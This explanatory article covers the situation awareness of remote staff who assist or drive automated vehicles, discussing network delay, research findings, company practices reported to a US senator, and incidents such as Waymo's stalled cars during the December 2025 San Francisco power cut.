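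The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person in a car that the government has authorised as self-driving but that may still need a human driver. This person is not responsible for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. After a takeover request, the protection lasts for a set transition period. The person then legally becomes the driver again, even if they have not yet worked out what the traffic around them is doing.

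## Remote staff who support driverless vehicles

A user-in-charge sits in the car and can look out of the window, but a driverless taxi or lorry (SAE Level 4) may have nobody on board who can drive. When its software cannot interpret a scene, a remote worker helps from a desk, perhaps on another continent, and knows about the scene only from data sent over a network.

### Three remote jobs

Companies and researchers use different names for this work, but it consists of three main jobs. A remote assistant answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, usually with a wheel and pedals or a joystick. A fleet monitor oversees many vehicles at once, like an air traffic controller. One employee may do more than one of these jobs.

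The jobs call for different SA. The entries below are inferences from the tasks, not experimental findings.

| Job | Level 1: perceive | Level 2: understand | Level 3: project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | What surrounds the vehicle, and what it is asking about | What the scene means, such as a closed lane, and what the vehicle will do with the answer | Whether the suggested path will still be clear when the vehicle takes it |
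| Remote driving | Speed, lane position, nearby road users, quality of the connection | Whether a gap is wide enough, and how the delay affects control | Where the vehicle and everyone else will be when a command takes effect |
| Fleet monitoring | Where the vehicles are, which have stopped, how many requests are waiting | Whether many separate problems have one cause | Where vehicles will block traffic, and whether staff will fall behind |

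Remote driving is the most demanding of the three for a single vehicle. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts describe a typical session. The operator receives a notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. Once the vehicle is in a safe state, the operator takes over, drives past the difficulty, brings the vehicle back to a safe state and returns control to the automation. The operator then watches until the connection ends. The remote driver therefore needs SA before taking control, and at the end has to judge whether the automation can handle the driving again.

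### What distance removes

A driver in a car feels it accelerate, tilt and lose grip. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) lists acceleration, speed, road gradient and the feel of the pedals among the things a remote operator finds hard to judge. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, add the weight of the load and the engine noises that can warn of a fault. They expect remote drivers, who cannot feel the speed, to check the speed indicator repeatedly. If so, a remote driver has to give attention to speed, which a practised driver in the car senses with hardly any.

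Cameras also change what the operator sees. There may be blind spots between them, and a flat picture contains fewer cues to depth. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a forward camera weakens motion parallax, which makes near objects seem to move past faster than distant ones. The article also describes a 2002 robot rescue competition in which an operator turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to examine something, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd because he believed the camera faced forward. A driver who turns to look out of a side window can feel which way their head is facing.

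Working remotely has some advantages. The operator may see all round the vehicle, use sensors that outperform human eyes, and receive information from other vehicles in the fleet. But each extra display takes attention, so designers are trying to combine the information instead of adding displays. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field test of three displays, including a bird's-eye view, in which people drove a full-size vehicle by remote control round a course of cones. They had to park, make a tight turn and stop exactly at a line. These tasks are well suited to testing whether a display restores the operator's sense of distance and width, but they involve no traffic, and how closely someone keeps to a planned path measures performance rather than SA.

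### Delay

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so if the video is delayed by 0.3 seconds, the car has travelled about 4.2 metres since the camera recorded the picture. A pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead on the screen is already less than 16 metres from the car.

The command then has to travel back to the vehicle. The company Motional told a US Senate office that information took 300 milliseconds to get from its vehicles to its staff and 80 milliseconds to get back. With those delays, a remotely driven car going 50 kilometres an hour would travel 5.3 metres, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

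There is no agreed safe limit for delay. *Updating our understanding* cites a telecoms company's figure of 50 milliseconds, beyond which the picture is too old to be useful. The Senate office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights* gives a maximum of 170 milliseconds for the whole loop, including the driver's response. No remote driver could meet this limit as stated, because even a person waiting to press a button when a light comes on usually takes about 200 milliseconds.

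Remote driving is even harder when the delay varies. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* calls effective operation nearly impossible when the delay is both long and variable. Research on automaticity suggests a reason, although this is an inference. If the delay is constant, a driver could learn to steer slightly early to compensate, but a changing delay offers no consistent pattern to learn.

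A predictive display is meant to compensate for video delay by showing where the vehicle should be now. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, studied such a display at a delay of 150 milliseconds, which they consider typical of current mobile networks. The display can correct for the car's own movement using its speed and steering angle, but it cannot show a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after the camera recorded the picture.

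### Starting without knowledge of the scene

A driver who gets a takeover request has to rebuild SA, but has at least been on the same road in the same weather. Remote staff may connect to a car on a street they have never seen, without knowing what happened a minute earlier.

*Updating our understanding* reports field trials in which operators helped semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. When the vehicle could specify that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too rough, operators took about 29 seconds to gain SA. When it could not specify the cause, they took 162 seconds on average. The times will not carry over exactly from these robot vehicles to taxis in traffic, but the large difference suggests that a vehicle should report why it has stopped. A recording of the few seconds before the request for help might also be useful, and at least one company offers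 this.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says its remote assistants typically answer its cars' questions within seconds. They can answer this quickly partly because the questions are narrow. To tell a car whether a lane is closed, an assistant needs to look at the lane, not understand the whole street. But an assistant who looks only for that answer may miss something the question did not cover.

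### Measuring remote operators' awareness

Linkov and Vanžura found little research on remote drivers' situation awareness, so much of their review draws on drones, robots and ordinary driving. They recommend using SAGAT on a test track, where a safety driver in the car can take control while the remote driver's screens are blank. On public roads, they prefer eye tracking or ratings by expert observers. Both are easier with remote drivers than with ordinary ones because remote drivers sit in an office. A UKRI project, *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles*, aims to study people controlling real vehicles, since much of the existing work relies on simulation.

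*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) examined what people take in from video alone. Ten licensed drivers watched eight silent films of British roads, four of which had an inset showing the view behind. After each film, the drivers said aloud what was happening and what they thought would happen next. The researchers sorted everything the drivers mentioned into themes instead of scoring answers to fixed questions.

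The road accounted for 30 per cent of what people mentioned when describing the scene, and other vehicles for 21 per cent. The amount people reported varied greatly, with one person reporting 90 per cent less than another. A few did not mention an abandoned refuse lorry, although its driver might have been walking along the road ahead. The rear view had no clear effect, and one participant ignored it the first time because he did not know what it was.

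An open question can reveal knowledge that SAGAT would miss, such as a correct judgement that nothing dangerous is about to happen. But the answers also depend on how talkative people are, so the person who said 90 per cent less did not necessarily understand that much less. Participants in the study also did not have to make decisions, drive or work with a delay.

There is even less evidence on how many vehicles one person can follow. Linkov and Vanžura cite one study suggesting that operating several vehicles in parallel may reduce SA, and another that found no significant reduction. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people answered SAGAT questions about each of two simulated ground vehicles at five pauses in each run. Asking about each vehicle separately is sensible because an average could hide that someone was following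 one vehicle closely and neglecting the other. But the experiment compared training methods, so its results don't show how many vehicles a company should assign to each employee.

The number of vehicles one person can support must also depend on the job. A remote driver can attend to only one moving vehicle, while an assistant can serve many as long as few of them need help at the same time.

### Whether driving experience transfers

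Mutzenich and colleagues' participants used their knowledge of driving. They inferred that a delivery van would keep stopping because its driver was looking for an address, and that a pedestrian who seemed lost in thought might step into the road. In Endsley's terms, they matched the films to schemas, which they used to understand the situation and project what would happen next.

Participants also made the kinds of mistakes that schemas make more likely. One participant said that he had indicated before passing a parked vehicle, which the film could not have shown. Another had seen an ambulance and expected an accident further on, but there was none. Some misjudged the car's speed, including one who was sure it was going much faster than 30 miles an hour, although the researchers had kept to the speed limits.

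This study had no group of inexperienced drivers, so it cannot show that experience helped. The hazard-prediction tests described earlier are better evidence, because experienced drivers did better than novices at predicting hazards from film. But Linkov and Vanžura cite an experiment in which that advantage disappeared if the last image stayed on the screen. A remote assistant looking at a stationary car also has an image that stays on the screen. Experience may therefore matter most when the assistant has to answer quickly or the scene is changing, and less when there is time to look around.

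Nobody in these experiments used car-handling skills. A practised driver corrects the steering automatically, guided partly by the feel of the wheel and the movement of their body. At a remote desk, much of this feedback is missing and the rest arrives late. An experienced driver's automatic corrections would probably come too late or be too large, so the driver might weave like a learner until they had practised with the new controls. This prediction follows from what is known about automaticity, but these studies did not test it.

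Linkov and Vanžura suggest that people who play a lot of three-dimensional computer games may be better at remote driving, and cite a study in which players of shooting games had better spatial orientation when flying drones. However, some remote operators have said that remote driving feels like a game, which could make them less careful about the safety of the people in the car.

### What companies allow

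In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies about their remote staff. Their replies and his office's report on them, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), are the fullest public account of the work, although most of the information comes from the companies themselves. The table shows five of the seven companies.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
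|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

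Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Waymo's letter, the assistants do not monitor vehicles. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it and then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. About half the assistants are in the Philippines, while a team based in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Only that team may use the tool that moves a stopped car slowly forward to get it off a fast road, and by February 2026 no one had used it outside training.

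This arrangement avoids the main problem of supervising partial automation, since nobody has to watch a screen for hours waiting for a rare failure, but assistants start each task with no knowledge of the scene. Waymo judges its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which may discourage them from double-checking. Zoox staff both monitor the fleet and answer requests. At Aurora, assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that a lorry whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

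Unlike the other companies, Tesla allows remote driving. It wrote in its letter that staff may take direct control only after other measures have failed and when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the speed limit greatly reduces the risk from a delayed picture.

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to monitor it. The company later began removing these monitors, and in August 2026 Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. A monitor in the car could become bored or trust the car too much, but had followed the journey, could feel the car move and could intervene without a network connection. A remote employee has none of those advantages and normally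 becomes involved only after receiving a request for help from the car or a passenger. Removing the monitor therefore makes safety depend much more on the car detecting when it needs help.

### When the remote answer is wrong

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. The office doubts this because, in a case the National Transportation Safety Board investigated in 2026, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

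The companies' assurance is more convincing when an assistant suggests a path than when the assistant answers a question of fact. If a cyclist rides into the suggested path, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as one did in a video that Waymo published. But a car often sends a question because its software can't establish a fact with confidence. If the assistant gets that fact wrong, the car may have no better information with which to reject the answer.

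Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence. Waymo requires its staff in the Philippines to hold a local licence and trains them in American road rules. A licence shows that someone once learned the rules, but recognising a situation at a glance takes experience. An assistant who has never driven among American school buses might know the rule but be slower to recognise when it applies. No experiment described here tests this, and the mistake could equally have been caused by a poor picture or haste.

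### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

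Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that its choice was safe. With so many signals out, these requests spiked and a backlog built up. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

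SFist's *Waymo Cars Were Looking for Human Remote Confirmations at Intersections During Blackout* (2025) says the cars asked staff to take remote control of them. Waymo mentions only requests for confirmation, which fits its later statement that its staff have never driven cars remotely.

A backlog of stationary cars can form quickly even if every assistant understands every junction perfectly, because requests can arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten assistants serve a city and each request takes 20 seconds, so together they can answer 30 a minute. They keep up easily with 20 requests a minute. If a power cut doubles the number to 40, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than three minutes.

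Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. The system depended on requests being mostly independent, so that few cars would need help at once, but the power cut caused many cars to request help at the same time. An assistant looking at a picture of one dark junction could not tell the most important fact, that a third of the city was dark. Someone monitoring the fleet could have recognised this and answered the cars as a group. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests, the length of the delays, or when its staff realised how widespread the problem was.

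According to a comment from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo then updated its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it addresses a kind of event the fleet has already faced. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so staff might lose contact with the cars when many of them needed help.

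Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars in San Francisco had to be towed on 4 July 2026 after their batteries ran out in holiday traffic. It is unclear whether remote staff could have prevented this, but a fleet monitor would typically be expected to notice that a group of trapped cars is running low on charge.

### Rules for remote work

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in March 2026, and he called for federal oversight (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). California sets training requirements for remote staff. An industry group published voluntary guidance in 2023, and Waymo says an outside auditor found in 2025 that its programme followed the guidance.

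None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its vehicles receive remote help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of safety because its cars resolve most of them unaided. To judge whether the school bus lapse was rare or common, outsiders would need to know at least how many answers from remote staff changed what a car did and how many of those answers were wrong.
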